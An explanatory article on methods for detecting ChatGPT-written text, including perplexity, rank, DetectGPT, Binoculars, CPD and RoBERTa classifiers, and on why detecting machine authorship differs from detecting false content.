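# Detecting text written by ChatGPT, and how this differs from detecting false text

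## What is the difference between text from ChatGPT and fake text?

ChatGPT is a chatbot that the American company OpenAI released on November 30, 2022. It answers questions and writes essays, summaries, reviews, news stories and computer code on request, and by February 2026 about 900 million people were using it every week. From the start, teachers, editors and publishers wanted to know whether a person or a program had written a text. Other people cared more about whether to believe it, because ChatGPT can write fluent falsehoods, sometimes by accident and sometimes because a user asks for them.

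Source detection and truth assessment are separate research problems. Source detection means deciding whether a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, wrote a text. Truth assessment means deciding whether what the text says is false. Fake text, in this second sense, is text that presents false content as fact, whoever or whatever wrote it. ChatGPT can produce an accurate paragraph and a person can write a fake one, so answering one question doesn't answer the other. Researchers have often treated the two as one problem, partly because the word "fake" is used for both machine-written and false text.

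### How ChatGPT produces text

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software draws one token from that distribution, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, until it draws a special token that ends the passage. Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019), in *Defending Against Neural Fake News*, write the probability of a whole document $x$ as the product of these steps:

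$$p(x) = \prod_{i=1}^{N} p(x_i \mid x_1 \dots x_{i-1})$$

Here $x_i$ is the token at position $i$ and $N$ is the number of tokens.

Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Australia is", and a weak model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.80, "Sydney" 0.12, "Melbourne" 0.05 and everything else 0.03 combined. Developers often discard the least likely tokens before drawing one. Nucleus sampling, the method that Zellers and colleagues mostly used, keeps the most probable tokens until their probabilities add up to a set share, such as 96%, and draws only from those. In this example it would keep the three cities and draw "Sydney" about one time in eight. The false sentence would read just as smoothly as the true one. Training shifts probability towards good answers, and ChatGPT can now search the web and work through a problem before it answers, which helps it get facts right, but it still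 draws tokens in the same way whether the sentence is true or false.

ChatGPT is also a product whose underlying model OpenAI has replaced many times. It launched with GPT-3.5. GPT-4 followed in March 2023, GPT-4o in May 2024 and GPT-5 in August 2025, and after that new versions came every month or two. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presented the two newest models, one for the hardest projects and one for everyday work. GPT-6.2 Sol is now the default, as the Spanish news site Qué! reported in *OpenAI jubila GPT-5.6 y pone a GPT-6.2 Sol por defecto* (2026), and GPT-5.6 leaves ChatGPT on December 23. So an experiment on "ChatGPT" from January 2023 tested GPT-3.5, which is no longer available in ChatGPT.

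OpenAI also changes a model's style without changing its name. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an update on March 16, 2026 reduced teaser-style phrasing in GPT-5.3 Instant, and one on May 28 gave GPT-5.5 Instant fewer overlong or bullet-heavy answers. A reader or a detector (any method that scores a text for machine authorship) might have learned to look for those habits. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-5.1 in March 2026, existing conversations continued with a newer model, so a single chat can contain text from two models.

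### The two-step procedure

Sohail, Farhat and colleagues (2023), in *Decoding ChatGPT*, surveyed 109 articles about ChatGPT published up to March 25, 2023. In a passage on ethics, they describe two possible steps for identifying fake text from ChatGPT. The first is to establish whether ChatGPT wrote the text, and the second is to judge whether the text is fake or genuine. They call the first step relatively new, and say the second belongs to a "well-established domain" whose algorithms can tag fake text "with significant accuracy".

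Both claims need testing. For the second step, Sohail and colleagues give no accuracy figure and cite only one work, a 2020 survey of fake-news research by Zhou and Zafarani. The first step is new only for ChatGPT, since Zellers's team had trained a detector for machine-written news three years before ChatGPT existed. But ChatGPT did pose a new difficulty, because several successful older methods use the model's token probabilities, which, as Dhaini, Poelman and Erdogan (2023) point out in *Detecting ChatGPT*, OpenAI did not show to ChatGPT's users at the time.

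Taken literally, the procedure selects only text that is both false and written by ChatGPT. The first step discards lies written by people and false articles from other companies' models, so nobody checks whether they are true. This is fine for someone who wants to study or police ChatGPT, but it is a serious gap for someone who wants to stop falsehoods. A table of the possible cases makes the gap easier to see.

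| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| **A person wrote it** | A reporter's accurate story about Argentina's tax on grain exports | The longest-surviving known hoax article on Wikipedia |
| **A machine wrote it** | A correct ChatGPT summary of the reporter's story | ChatGPT's 2023 output stating that the Australian mayor Brian Hood had gone to prison for bribery |

Hood was in fact the whistleblower in the bribery case and was never charged. The example of the Wikipedia hoax comes from *The Limitations of Stylometry for Detecting Machine-Generated Fake News* (Schuster, Shah and colleagues, 2019), which mentions a study that found many of the hoax's "facts" were true ones its author had altered slightly.

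The same model can produce both true and false statements about a single article. Schuster and colleagues gave a model a CNN article about the Argentine tax and had it answer questions about the story. When asked what farmers said higher taxes would do, it gave an answer that a human annotator marked as true. When asked who had appealed for dialogue and respect, it named Hilda Duhalde, an opponent of the president, although the appeal had come from the president, Cristina Fernandez. A long document usually contains many statements, some of which may be true and others false, so "is this text fake?" often has no single answer even when every fact is known.

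In *Adapting Fake News Detection to the Era of Large Language Models*, Su, Cardie and Nakov (2023) built collections of real and fake news that include both human-written and machine-written articles of each kind. They started from existing collections of human-written news, then used ChatGPT to paraphrase real stories and generate fake ones. Their larger set, mostly celebrity gossip, holds 8,168 human-written real articles, 4,169 machine-written real ones, and 4,084 fake ones each from humans and ChatGPT. Experimenters can use such a set to check whether a fake-news detector responds to falsehood or just to machine authorship.

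### Two meanings of "fake"

In ordinary English, "fake" can mean counterfeit. A forged signature is fake because the wrong person wrote it, even if every word above it is true. Machine-written text that passes for human writing is fake in this sense, and some researchers use the word that way. In *Real or Fake Text?*, a game that Dugan and colleagues built, players judged whether a machine had written part of a passage and, if so, where the human writing stopped, but not whether the passage was true.

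The best-known example of mixing up the two senses is Grover, a model that Zellers's team at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence built in 2019. Given a headline such as "Link Found Between Vaccines and Autism", Grover could write the rest of the article in the style of a chosen newspaper. The team was concerned about "neural fake news", by which they meant targeted propaganda, written by a neural network, that closely imitates real news. They described the problem as a contest between an adversary, who generates fake stories, and a verifier, who classifies stories as real or fake.

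The Grover detector was trained to distinguish machine-written news articles from human-written ones. Grover wrote new bodies for 10,000 news articles from April 2019, and another 10,000 articles from that month served as the human-written examples. The detector learned from 5,000 of each, labelled "Machine" or "Human" according to who wrote them, regardless of whether they contained anything false. The largest version of Grover, turned into a detector, labelled about 92% of test articles correctly. That was a good result for source detection in 2019, but it does not measure how well the system recognised false news.

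Oddly, the same team built its detector to distinguish only between human and machine writing, although it had articles that roughly matched the full two-by-two table. For a separate test with human raters, it prepared 100 articles of each of four kinds: news by people, news by Grover, propaganda by people and propaganda by Grover. (Propaganda is not always false, so the match with the table is loose.) Raters gave the human-written propaganda an average of 2.19 out of 3 for trustworthiness and Grover's rewritten propaganda 2.42. Near the end of their paper, Zellers and colleagues acknowledged that their detectors "primarily leverage distributional features rather than evidence". They also noted that some news sites already published truthful stories from automatic templates, and warned against flagging real news as machine-generated.

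Treating machine-written news as fake was more defensible in 2019 than it is now. Su and colleagues grant that when few people had text generators, machine-written news could arguably be assumed to come mostly from malicious actors. They add that most research since then has kept counting machine-written text as fake regardless of its content, although reputable news agencies now draft and polish articles with AI. Schuster's team objected to this assumption within months of Grover's release. They labelled their own test articles by truth instead of origin, and argued that once ordinary writers use auto-completion, a "machine" label on a text "might not indicate anything at all about its trustworthiness". They also tested whether style can reveal falsehoods in machine-written text, with mostly discouraging results.

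### Who wrote it: three different questions

"Did ChatGPT write this?" sounds like one question, but people who ask it may want to know any of three things.

People who ask whether ChatGPT wrote a text often want to know whether any language model wrote it. A teacher who forbids AI help, for example, does not much care which company supplied it. Checking for any model is source detection in the general sense, and research on it is older than ChatGPT.

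An investigator tracing a propaganda campaign may need to know whether ChatGPT or a rival such as Google's Gemini wrote the text. Deciding which model wrote a text is called attribution, and it takes a different kind of test from detection. Dhaini and colleagues explain that without access to ChatGPT's internals, detection means sorting texts into two classes, human and machine. If all the machine examples came from ChatGPT, the detector has no separate class for Gemini and must label Gemini's text either human or machine. A positive result then shows only that the text resembles the ChatGPT samples more than the human ones, not that ChatGPT wrote it. OpenAI's models can also write text outside ChatGPT. For example, OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026 but left it available to software developers, so anything it wrote the following month did not come from ChatGPT.

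A person and a model can also write a text together. CHEAT, a 2023 dataset of abstracts for computer science papers that Dhaini's team describe, uses ChatGPT in three ways. In "Generate", ChatGPT writes an abstract from the title and keywords. In "Polish", it improves an abstract that a person wrote. In "Mix", the dataset's makers combine sentences from human and polished abstracts. All three count as ChatGPT text in the dataset, which has 35,304 such abstracts and 15,395 written by people. But a polished abstract reports findings that a human scientist obtained and wrote up first, so its truth depends mostly on that scientist. Labelling it only as human or ChatGPT text leaves out most of what an editor would want to know.

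### How to measure a detector's mistakes

A detector can miss machine-written text or wrongly flag human-written text, and a single accuracy figure doesn't distinguish between these errors. Researchers therefore report both the true positive rate, which is the share of machine-written texts the detector flags, and the false positive rate, which is the share of human-written texts it flags.

People can also act as detectors. Sohail and colleagues describe an experiment in which Gao and colleagues asked reviewers to tell real medical abstracts from ones generated by an early version of ChatGPT. The reviewers caught 68% of the generated abstracts and wrongly flagged 14% of the real ones.

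Most software detectors give each text a score, and somebody has to choose a decision threshold, the score above which a text counts as machine-written. For example, a detector might give four machine-written texts the scores 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and four human-written texts the scores 0.7, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1.

| Threshold | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 2 of 4 (50%) | 0 of 4 (0%) |
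| 0.50 | 3 of 4 (75%) | 1 of 4 (25%) |
| 0.25 | 4 of 4 (100%) | 2 of 4 (50%) |

The detector is the same in every row. With a lower threshold, it catches more machine text but also mislabels more people's writing as machine text. No threshold in this example catches all the machine text without mislabeling anyone's writing.

Researchers use the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to compare detectors without choosing a threshold. The curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold changes. The area under it equals the chance that the detector scores a random machine text above a random human text. In the example, the machine text scores higher in 13 of the 16 possible pairs of one machine text and one human text, so the AUROC is 13/16, or about 0.81. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

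A detector can have a high AUROC and still use a poor threshold, or have no threshold good enough for a user who cannot tolerate false accusations. The largest Grover detector, for example, was better at ranking articles than at labelling them. When it compared two articles with the same headline, date and other details, one by a person and one by the largest Grover generator, it gave the machine-written article the higher machine score 98.8% of the time. When it had to label one article at a time, its accuracy fell to 91.6%. A teacher with a single essay faces the harder task of labelling, because there is no matching human version to compare it with.

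## How can word probabilities show that a machine wrote a text?

Software can run a language model over a text and record the probability the model gives each token, given the tokens before it. Machine-written text tends to get higher probabilities than human writing, and a family of detectors relies on this difference. Researchers call them zero-shot detectors because they need no training on labelled examples, although someone still has to choose a decision threshold.

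Models tend to write more predictable text than people do, partly because they select likely tokens most often and may discard the least likely ones. People choose words to express a particular meaning, and the word they need is often not the one a model would rank first.

### Perplexity

The simplest score is perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a model. For a text $x$ of $N$ tokens it is

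$$\mathrm{PPL}(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p(x_i \mid x_1 \dots x_{i-1})\right)$$

This is the same as dividing 1 by the probability of the whole text and taking the $N$th root. Suppose a model gives the four tokens of a short text the probabilities 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.125. Their product is 1/128, so the perplexity is the fourth root of 128, or about 3.4. On average, the model was about as uncertain as if it had been choosing among 3.4 equally likely tokens. If the four tokens of another text have the probabilities 0.5, 0.02, 0.1 and 0.05, the product is 1/20,000 and the perplexity is about 11.9. A detector with a threshold of 6 would flag only the first text as machine-written.

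In a text this short, one improbable word raises the perplexity a lot. If that word's probability were 0.25 instead of 0.02, the second text's perplexity would fall from 11.9 to 6.3.

### Ranks

A token's probability doesn't show how good the alternatives were. After "She opened the", dozens of nouns would fit, so a token with a probability of 0.05 may be one of the best available. After "The capital of Australia is", a token with the same probability is a poor choice. A token's rank takes the alternatives into account:

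$$r_i = 1 + \text{the number of tokens more probable than } x_i \text{ at position } i$$

*GLTR* (Gehrmann, Strobelt and Rush, 2019) presents a tool that colours each word in a text by its rank among a language model's predictions. The top 10 predictions are green, the rest of the top 100 yellow, the rest of the top 1,000 red, and everything else purple. Machine text comes out mostly green and yellow. One passage by the largest version of GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, had no purple words, even though a much smaller version of GPT-2 ranked the words.

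To test the idea, Gehrmann and colleagues took 50 articles from each of six sources, three of human text and three of machine text. The share of words in each colour band separated the two kinds of text with an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.71 for average probability. The human texts used words from outside the top 100 about 2.4 times as often as the machine texts. The colours raised the share of texts that 35 students judged correctly from 54% to 72%. Gehrmann and colleagues distinguished detecting machine text from detecting misinformation because they were studying "the statistical signature and not the content of text".

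### Comparing a text with altered copies of itself

Ranks and perplexity both depend on the subject. A plain text on a familiar topic scores as predictable whoever wrote it. Mitchell, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *DetectGPT*, dealt with this by giving each text its own baseline. Their method has three steps:

1. A second model, T5, blanks out two-word stretches until about 15% of the words are gone, then fills the gaps with words of its own. It does this about 100 times, producing 100 slightly different copies.
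2. The scoring model computes the log probability of the original and of every copy.
3. The detector subtracts the copies' average from the original's score.

In symbols, with $\tilde{x}$ for an altered copy and $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over copies:

$$d(x) = \ln p(x) - \mathbb{E}\left[\ln p(\tilde{x})\right]$$

The hypothesis is that machine text sits near a local peak of the model's probability function, so almost any small change lowers the text's probability. Changes to human text may lower or raise its probability, so $d$ should be close to zero. Dividing $d$ by the standard deviation of the copies' scores makes the measure slightly more accurate.

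The results supported the hypothesis well when the same model wrote and scored the text. For news articles by GPT-NeoX, an open model with 20 billion parameters, DetectGPT had an AUROC of 0.95, compared with 0.81 for the best older method, which was based on ranks. A single threshold of just under 0.1 also worked fairly well across several kinds of writing.

DetectGPT is slow, because the model has to score every copy from start to finish. Bao, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Fast-DetectGPT*, removed the copies. They keep the text fixed and ask, at each position, how the actual token compares with others the model might have produced there. One pass over the text gives all the probabilities needed:

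$$d(x) = \frac{\ln p(x) - \tilde{\mu}}{\tilde{\sigma}}$$

Here $\tilde{\mu}$ and $\tilde{\sigma}$ are the mean and standard deviation of the total log probability the text would have if the model redrew each token independently, given the original words before it.

For example, suppose four tokens are possible at one position, with probabilities 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.125. The average log probability of a random draw is −1.21, with a standard deviation of 0.57. If the text contains the most likely token, whose log probability is −0.69, the score at that position is about 0.9. Either of the two least likely tokens would score −1.5. Small differences add up over a longer text, so if the log probabilities at 100 such positions exceed −1.21 by an average of just 0.17, the whole text scores about 3.

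Bao and colleagues observed scores of roughly 3 for machine text and about 0 for human text. But tokens sampled from the scoring model's distribution would also average exactly 0, by the definition of $\tilde{\mu}$. A score of 3 therefore means that the machine text contains more of the likely tokens than sampling from the scoring model would produce. Discarding unlikely tokens during generation has this effect, and Mitchell and colleagues found that it made machine text slightly easier to detect on average.

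Fast-DetectGPT was quicker and more accurate than DetectGPT. It did a job in four minutes that took DetectGPT about 22 hours, a speedup of 340 times.

### The capybara problem

Machine text can be surprising to a detector that has only the answer and not the user's request. In *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*, Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist. The request makes the words "capybara" and "black holes" predictable, but without it they are a very unlikely combination. The passage's perplexity was well above the average for both human and machine text, and DetectGPT classified it as human.

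Binoculars, their detector, compares the surprise in a text with the surprise that a machine's own choices would cause at the same positions. It uses two closely related models, $a$ and $b$:

$$B(x) = \frac{\sum_i \ln p_b(x_i \mid x_{<i})}{\sum_i \sum_v p_a(v \mid x_{<i}) \, \ln p_b(v \mid x_{<i})}$$

Here $x_{<i}$ is all the tokens before position $i$, and $v$ ranges over the vocabulary. The numerator measures how surprising the actual tokens are under model $b$, and equals the log perplexity up to a constant factor. The denominator, the cross-perplexity, measures how surprising model $a$'s predictions are under model $b$. Almost any next word is hard to predict after a mention of an astrophysicist capybara, so both the numerator and the denominator grow and the ratio stays low. The capybara passage scored 0.73. Human text averages about 1, and the detector flags anything below 0.901.

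Like Binoculars, Fast-DetectGPT corrects for positions where the next word is hard to predict, but it subtracts the expected value instead of dividing by it. In Hans and colleagues' much stricter test on news, stories and student essays, Binoculars detected over 90% of texts by GPT-3.5, then the standard ChatGPT model, while wrongly flagging only one human text in 10,000. With its usual threshold, it also detected about 90% of a large set of GPT-4 answers. It was much weaker in languages such as Urdu and Bulgarian, where it misclassified many machine texts as human.

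### ChatGPT's probabilities are not available

All these formulas need the probability of every token in a given text, and nobody outside OpenAI can get those numbers from ChatGPT. In early 2023, most commercial models, including OpenAI's GPT-3, could return these probabilities for text that a user supplied, but Mitchell and colleagues named ChatGPT as an exception. For a time, developers could get the probabilities of GPT-4's few most likely next tokens, and a detector called Glimpse estimated the rest from them. OpenAI's programming interface no longer supplies those either, according to *kNNProxy* (Wong, Li and colleagues, 2026).

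Researchers therefore score ChatGPT's text with another model, usually a small open one, as a stand-in. This works because language models learn from much of the same human writing and so assign similar probabilities to words. Detection is somewhat less accurate with a stand-in, as the results from Bao and colleagues show. The first two columns in the table below give averages across four open models (GPT-2, OPT, GPT-J and GPT-NeoX). The stand-in throughout is GPT-Neo, which has 2.7 billion parameters. All figures are AUROCs.

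| Detector | Open models, scored by themselves | Same models, scored by GPT-Neo | ChatGPT, scored by GPT-Neo | GPT-4, scored by GPT-Neo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DetectGPT | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.91 |

The switch lowered DetectGPT's score far more than Fast-DetectGPT's, and on GPT-4's text DetectGPT was not much better than guessing. On ChatGPT's text it did worse than plain average log probability, which scored 0.94. GPT-4's text was also harder to detect when false positives had to be rare. Fast-DetectGPT caught 87% of ChatGPT's stories at a false positive rate of 1%. It caught 89% of GPT-4's stories, but only at a false positive rate of nearly 10%.

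It isn't clear how to choose a good stand-in. In Mitchell and colleagues' tests, GPT-2 and GPT-Neo were better at scoring other models' text than the larger GPT-J. *Black-Box Detection of LLM-Generated Text Using Generalized Jensen-Shannon Divergence* (2025), however, reports that larger stand-ins generally improved older detectors on text from GPT-5's chat model.

A very small stand-in model can still be useful. *Beyond Global Scalars* (2026) presents NeuroStat, a detector that combines token probabilities with information about meaning. NeuroStat used a model with only half a billion parameters to score text from GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and three other recent models. AUROC was 0.03 to 0.07 lower for the closed models than for the open ones. This small gap is encouraging, but it doesn't show how much accuracy is lost by using a stand-in, because the same small model also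 scored the open models' text.

### HowkGPT and student homework

*HowkGPT* (Vasilatos, Alam and colleagues, 2023) was one of the first detectors aimed specifically at ChatGPT. It used the simplest score, perplexity, and computed it with GPT-2, an older model used in place of ChatGPT. The data came from ten questions in each of 32 courses at New York University Abu Dhabi. Each question had three answers by students and three by ChatGPT, making 960 of each.

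GPT-2 is far weaker than the models behind ChatGPT, but ChatGPT's answers still had comparatively low perplexity under GPT-2. In one example, ChatGPT continued a passage with the word "responsibly". Using the less natural "trustworthily" instead made the perplexity 3.2 times as high.

HowkGPT's main new idea is to set a separate threshold for each category of question. Professors had labelled each question by the kind of knowledge it required (factual, conceptual, procedural or metacognitive), the kind of thinking it required (such as remembering or evaluating), and whether the answer needed mathematics or code. HowkGPT detected ChatGPT's answers better with separate thresholds than with one threshold for all questions. This makes sense because a factual answer leaves less room for unusual wording than an essay, whoever writes it. But to set a threshold, a teacher needs answers of the same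 kind that are known to come from humans and from ChatGPT.

### Why some human writing looks machine-made

Low perplexity means that a text is predictable, but people often write predictable text too. Research papers, legal documents and instructions are full of standard phrases. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Salience of Low-Probability Tokens for AI-Generated Text Detection*, give the example of a human-written sentence that begins "We propose an efficient framework". Scientists and models both use this wording often, so its high probability is almost no help in identifying who wrote the sentence. When a detector averages over every token, such phrases can outweigh the few words that would help identify the author.

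Famous texts are an extreme case because a model that has met the same document many times in training can predict it almost word for word. Binoculars gave the United States Constitution a score of 0.76, well inside its machine range, and classified three of the 11 famous texts that Hans and colleagues tried as machine-written. They argue that this is consistent behaviour for a detector that measures whether a language model could plausibly have produced a text. People know that the Constitution predates ChatGPT, but a student who writes in a plain, conventional style could be falsely accused of using it.

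### Methods from 2026

Several newer methods are designed to get more information from the same probabilities. The newest OpenAI models used to generate text in their published tests are GPT-5 and GPT-5.4, both older than the GPT-6.2 models that ChatGPT now uses.

**Unlikely tokens.** Guo and colleagues ignore the stock phrases and look only at the least likely 15% of tokens in each text. In a trial with news articles, machine text was on average 9.7 times as probable as human text at these positions, but only 1.4 times as probable at the others. If $S$ is the set of low-probability positions, the basic score is

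$$z(x) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i \in S} \ln p(x_i \mid x_{<i})$$

The fuller version, Uncertainty++, corrects this score for its expected value, as Fast-DetectGPT does. It also adds a measure of how spread out the model's predictions are at the same positions, though this measure contributes little.

On scientific text, with GPT-J as the stand-in, Uncertainty++ had an AUROC of 0.94 for GPT-5, 0.93 for Gemini 3 Flash and 0.97 for GLM-4.5 Flash, while Fast-DetectGPT had 0.82, 0.91 and 0.92. But the improvement doesn't hold for every generator: on Reddit-style posts by GPT-4 Turbo, using all the tokens gave 0.95 and using only the unlikely ones gave 0.89. No method tested reached an AUROC of 0.80 on financial text by GPT-5. When GPT-5 paraphrased its own scientific text, the AUROC of Uncertainty++ fell from 0.94 to 0.78.

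Wong and colleagues try to make the stand-in model behave more like the suspected generator. They collect text from that generator and store many short passages, each with the token that followed it. When the stand-in scores a new text, the software finds the most similar stored passages and mixes their next tokens into the stand-in's predictions. The average AUROC over eight proprietary models was 0.99, compared with 0.89 for Fast-DetectGPT. However, the detector needs sample text from the generator, or from something similar, so it loses part of the advantage of a zero-shot method.

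Temperature is a setting that controls how evenly a model spreads probability across possible next words, with lower temperatures favoring the most likely words more strongly. NTS, a detector that *SPADE* (2026) describes in a comparison of methods, scores the same text at a low and a high temperature and uses the difference between the scores as its signal. It needs only one model.

**The effect of earlier context.** Tang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fixed-Context Likelihood*, introduced Context Perturbation Discrepancy, or CPD, in November 2026. It measures how much the earlier part of a text helps to predict each token. A single model scores the token twice, once with the full text before it ($p$) and once with only the preceding token ($q$). CPD then subtracts the gain that the model would expect at that position:

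$$\delta_i = \ln\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)} - \sum_v p(v)\ln\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

The detector adds up these differences and divides by their expected standard deviation.

In the earlier example, "The capital of Australia is", the model gave "Canberra" a probability of 0.80, "Sydney" 0.12, "Melbourne" 0.05 and everything else 0.03. Suppose that, given only the word "is", the model would give each city a probability of 0.0001. The full context then raises the log probability of "Canberra" by 8.99 and that of "Sydney" by 7.09. The expected gain is 8.25, treating everything else as a single option. Subtracting this from each city's gain gives "Canberra" a score of +0.74 and "Sydney" a score of −1.16. In this example the true answer looks more machine-made than the false one, so a high score is not a sign of falsehood.

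Tang and colleagues compared CPD with older methods on three collections of English text. GEN contains text from eight open models, including OpenAI's GPT-OSS. DetectRL-X contains text from four models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, and HART from six, including GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. All scoring used versions of Falcon-7B. The figures are AUROCs.

| Detector | GEN | DetectRL-X | HART |
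|---|---|---|---|
| Average log probability | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.76 |
| Binoculars | 0.46 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| NTS | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.93 |
| CPD | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.98 |

Three of the older methods did worse than guessing on GEN. Average log probability had an AUROC of 0.03 for GPT-OSS-20B, because Falcon almost always scored that model's text as less probable than human writing. For the larger GPT-OSS-120B, the machine text was usually more probable, and the AUROC was 0.78. These results undermine the assumption behind the older methods, since machine text is not always more probable than human text when a different model does the scoring, and the direction can change between two models from the same company. CPD kept the right direction for both models, with AUROCs of 0.78 and 0.96.

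CPD also depends heavily on its stand-in. Replacing Falcon-7B with Falcon-7B-Instruct, a version trained to follow instructions, lowered its AUROC on GEN from 0.94 to 0.80, mainly because human texts scored higher. Tampering as simple as deleting characters cut the share of machine texts that CPD caught on DetectRL-X from 66% to 21%, at a false positive rate of 5%.

HART includes human drafts that a model has rephrased, and machine drafts that a person or a program has made sound more human. CPD was better at separating texts by who wrote the first draft (AUROC 0.89) than by whose wording was in the final version (0.66). A scientist's abstract that ChatGPT has polished may therefore still score as human. That suits an editor who wants to know who did the original writing, but not one whose journal bans AI editing.

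## How are classifiers trained to recognise ChatGPT's text, and how well do they do?

A classifier is a model that learns from labelled examples to sort texts into classes. To build one that recognises ChatGPT's writing, developers collect texts by people and texts by ChatGPT, label each one, and adjust the model until its answers match the labels. They can do this without knowing ChatGPT's word probabilities or having a theory of what makes machine text different. However, it takes a lot of sample text, and the classifier's accuracy depends heavily on which samples they choose.

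### From text to verdict

Many of these classifiers start from RoBERTa, a neural network for reading text that Facebook's researchers released in 2019. Unlike ChatGPT, it reads a passage in both directions at once, and it learned to do so by filling in missing tokens. A RoBERTa classifier reaches its verdict in six steps:

1. Software splits the text into tokens and adds a special token at the start. RoBERTa takes at most 512 tokens, so users have to shorten a longer text or submit it in parts.
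2. The standard version of RoBERTa turns each token into a vector, a list of 768 numbers.
3. Twelve layers revise each vector in light of all the others, so "bank" ends up with different numbers in a text about rivers and a text about loans.
4. The final vector of the special token serves as a summary of the whole text. Call it $h$.
5. A linear layer multiplies the numbers in $h$ by learned weights and adds them up, once for each class. This gives a human score $z_0$ and a machine score $z_1$.
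6. The softmax function turns the two scores into a probability $\hat{y}$ that the text is machine-written, and the classifier flags the text if $\hat{y}$ is above the threshold.

In symbols, with $W$ for the weights and $b$ for a pair of constants:

$$z = Wh + b, \qquad \hat{y} = \frac{e^{z_1}}{e^{z_0} + e^{z_1}}$$

If a text has a human score of 0.4 and a machine score of 2.6, $\hat{y}$ is 0.90. A classifier flags this text at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.95.

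### What the labels teach

At first the linear layer's weights are random and the scores mean nothing. Training adjusts those weights, and usually RoBERTa's own as well, to reduce the cross-entropy loss over $M$ labelled texts:

$$L = -\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\left[\, y_j \ln \hat{y}_j + (1 - y_j)\ln(1 - \hat{y}_j) \,\right]$$

The label $y_j$ is 1 if a machine wrote text $j$ and 0 if a person did. A score of 0.90 gives a loss of 0.11 on a machine text and 2.30 on a human one. A score of 0.99 on a human text gives a loss of 4.61, so confident mistakes produce the largest losses. Each text's adjustment to $z_1$ is proportional to $\hat{y}_j - y_j$. At a score of 0.90, the adjustment is therefore nine times as large for a misjudged human text as for a correctly judged machine text.

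This formula does not depend on whether a text is true. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) prints several versions of a news story about a North Dakota bill on cultural training for legislators. Claude Sonnet 4's version quotes two senators, Maria Rodriguez and James Mitchell, who are not in the human-written article, while GPT-4.1's version invents no names. Both count as AI text, so training on such labels does not teach a classifier to treat them differently.

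The labels don't specify which differences between human and machine texts matter. If all the human examples were about sport and all the machine examples about finance, a classifier could reduce its loss to almost nothing by learning the topic. Developers try to prevent this by pairing human and machine texts on the same subject. But if a human abstract is in the training set and its machine version is in the test set, or the reverse, the classifier is tested on content it was trained on. *Analysis of Potential Generative AI Use in Abstracts of KAKENHI-Funded Projects* (2026), a study of Japanese research grants, avoids this by keeping each human abstract and its two machine versions in the same set, across 148,645 texts.

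### The collections that researchers built in 2023

Dhaini and colleagues surveyed the early academic work on detecting ChatGPT's text. They describe nine datasets. Eight appear below, and the ninth contains the English part of HC3 translated into French, along with new French examples.

| Collection | Kind of text | By people | By machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| HC3, English | Answers to questions | 58,546 | 26,903 |
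| HC3, Chinese | Answers to questions | 22,259 | 17,522 |
| Visualization abstracts | Scientific abstracts | 59,232 | 59,232 |
| CHEAT | Computer science abstracts | 15,395 | 35,304 |
| ArguGPT | Argumentative essays | 4,115 | 4,038 |
| MGTBench | Answers to questions | 2,817 | 2,817 |
| Medical texts | Abstracts and radiology reports | 2,200 | 2,200 |
| Restaurant reviews | Short reviews | 1,000 | 1,395 |
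| New York University Abu Dhabi homework | Student answers | 960 | 960 |

Of the six papers with listed methods, five adapt RoBERTa or a similar pretrained network. Three use perplexity, either alone (as HowkGPT does) or as a comparison. Some add older kinds of classifier, such as decision trees, which work from features the researchers choose in advance.

Dhaini and colleagues' survey gives no accuracy scores because the papers it covers used different datasets and measures, and only some included text designed to evade detection. Some papers didn't state which version of ChatGPT they had used. A ranking would therefore have reflected the difficulty of the tests as much as the quality of the detectors, and several later results support this.

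The survey also found no collection of ChatGPT-written news, true or false. Su and colleagues helped fill this gap with a news collection later in 2023. But the early ChatGPT classifiers were trained on homework, abstracts and forum answers, so their scores are weak evidence of how well they would work on fabricated news stories.

### HC3

The best-known of these collections is the Human ChatGPT Comparison Corpus, or HC3. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2023) published it in *How Close is ChatGPT to Human Experts?* within two months of ChatGPT's launch. Its English part has 24,322 questions. The human answers came from existing collections and Wikipedia. The team collected ChatGPT's answers by entering the questions on the ChatGPT website, starting a new conversation each time so that earlier answers couldn't influence later ones.

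HC3 is less varied than its size suggests. About 70% of the English questions and 88% of the human answers come from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The rest cover finance, medicine, computer science and general knowledge. On the general-knowledge questions, people wrote 35 words on average and ChatGPT wrote 132, so a classifier could separate many of those answers by counting words.

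The HC3 team trained RoBERTa on the English answers in a single pass through the data. They measured the results with the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged texts that really are machine-written) with the true positive rate:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{true positive rate}}{\text{precision} + \text{true positive rate}}$$

On complete answers the classifier had an F1 score of 99.82%.

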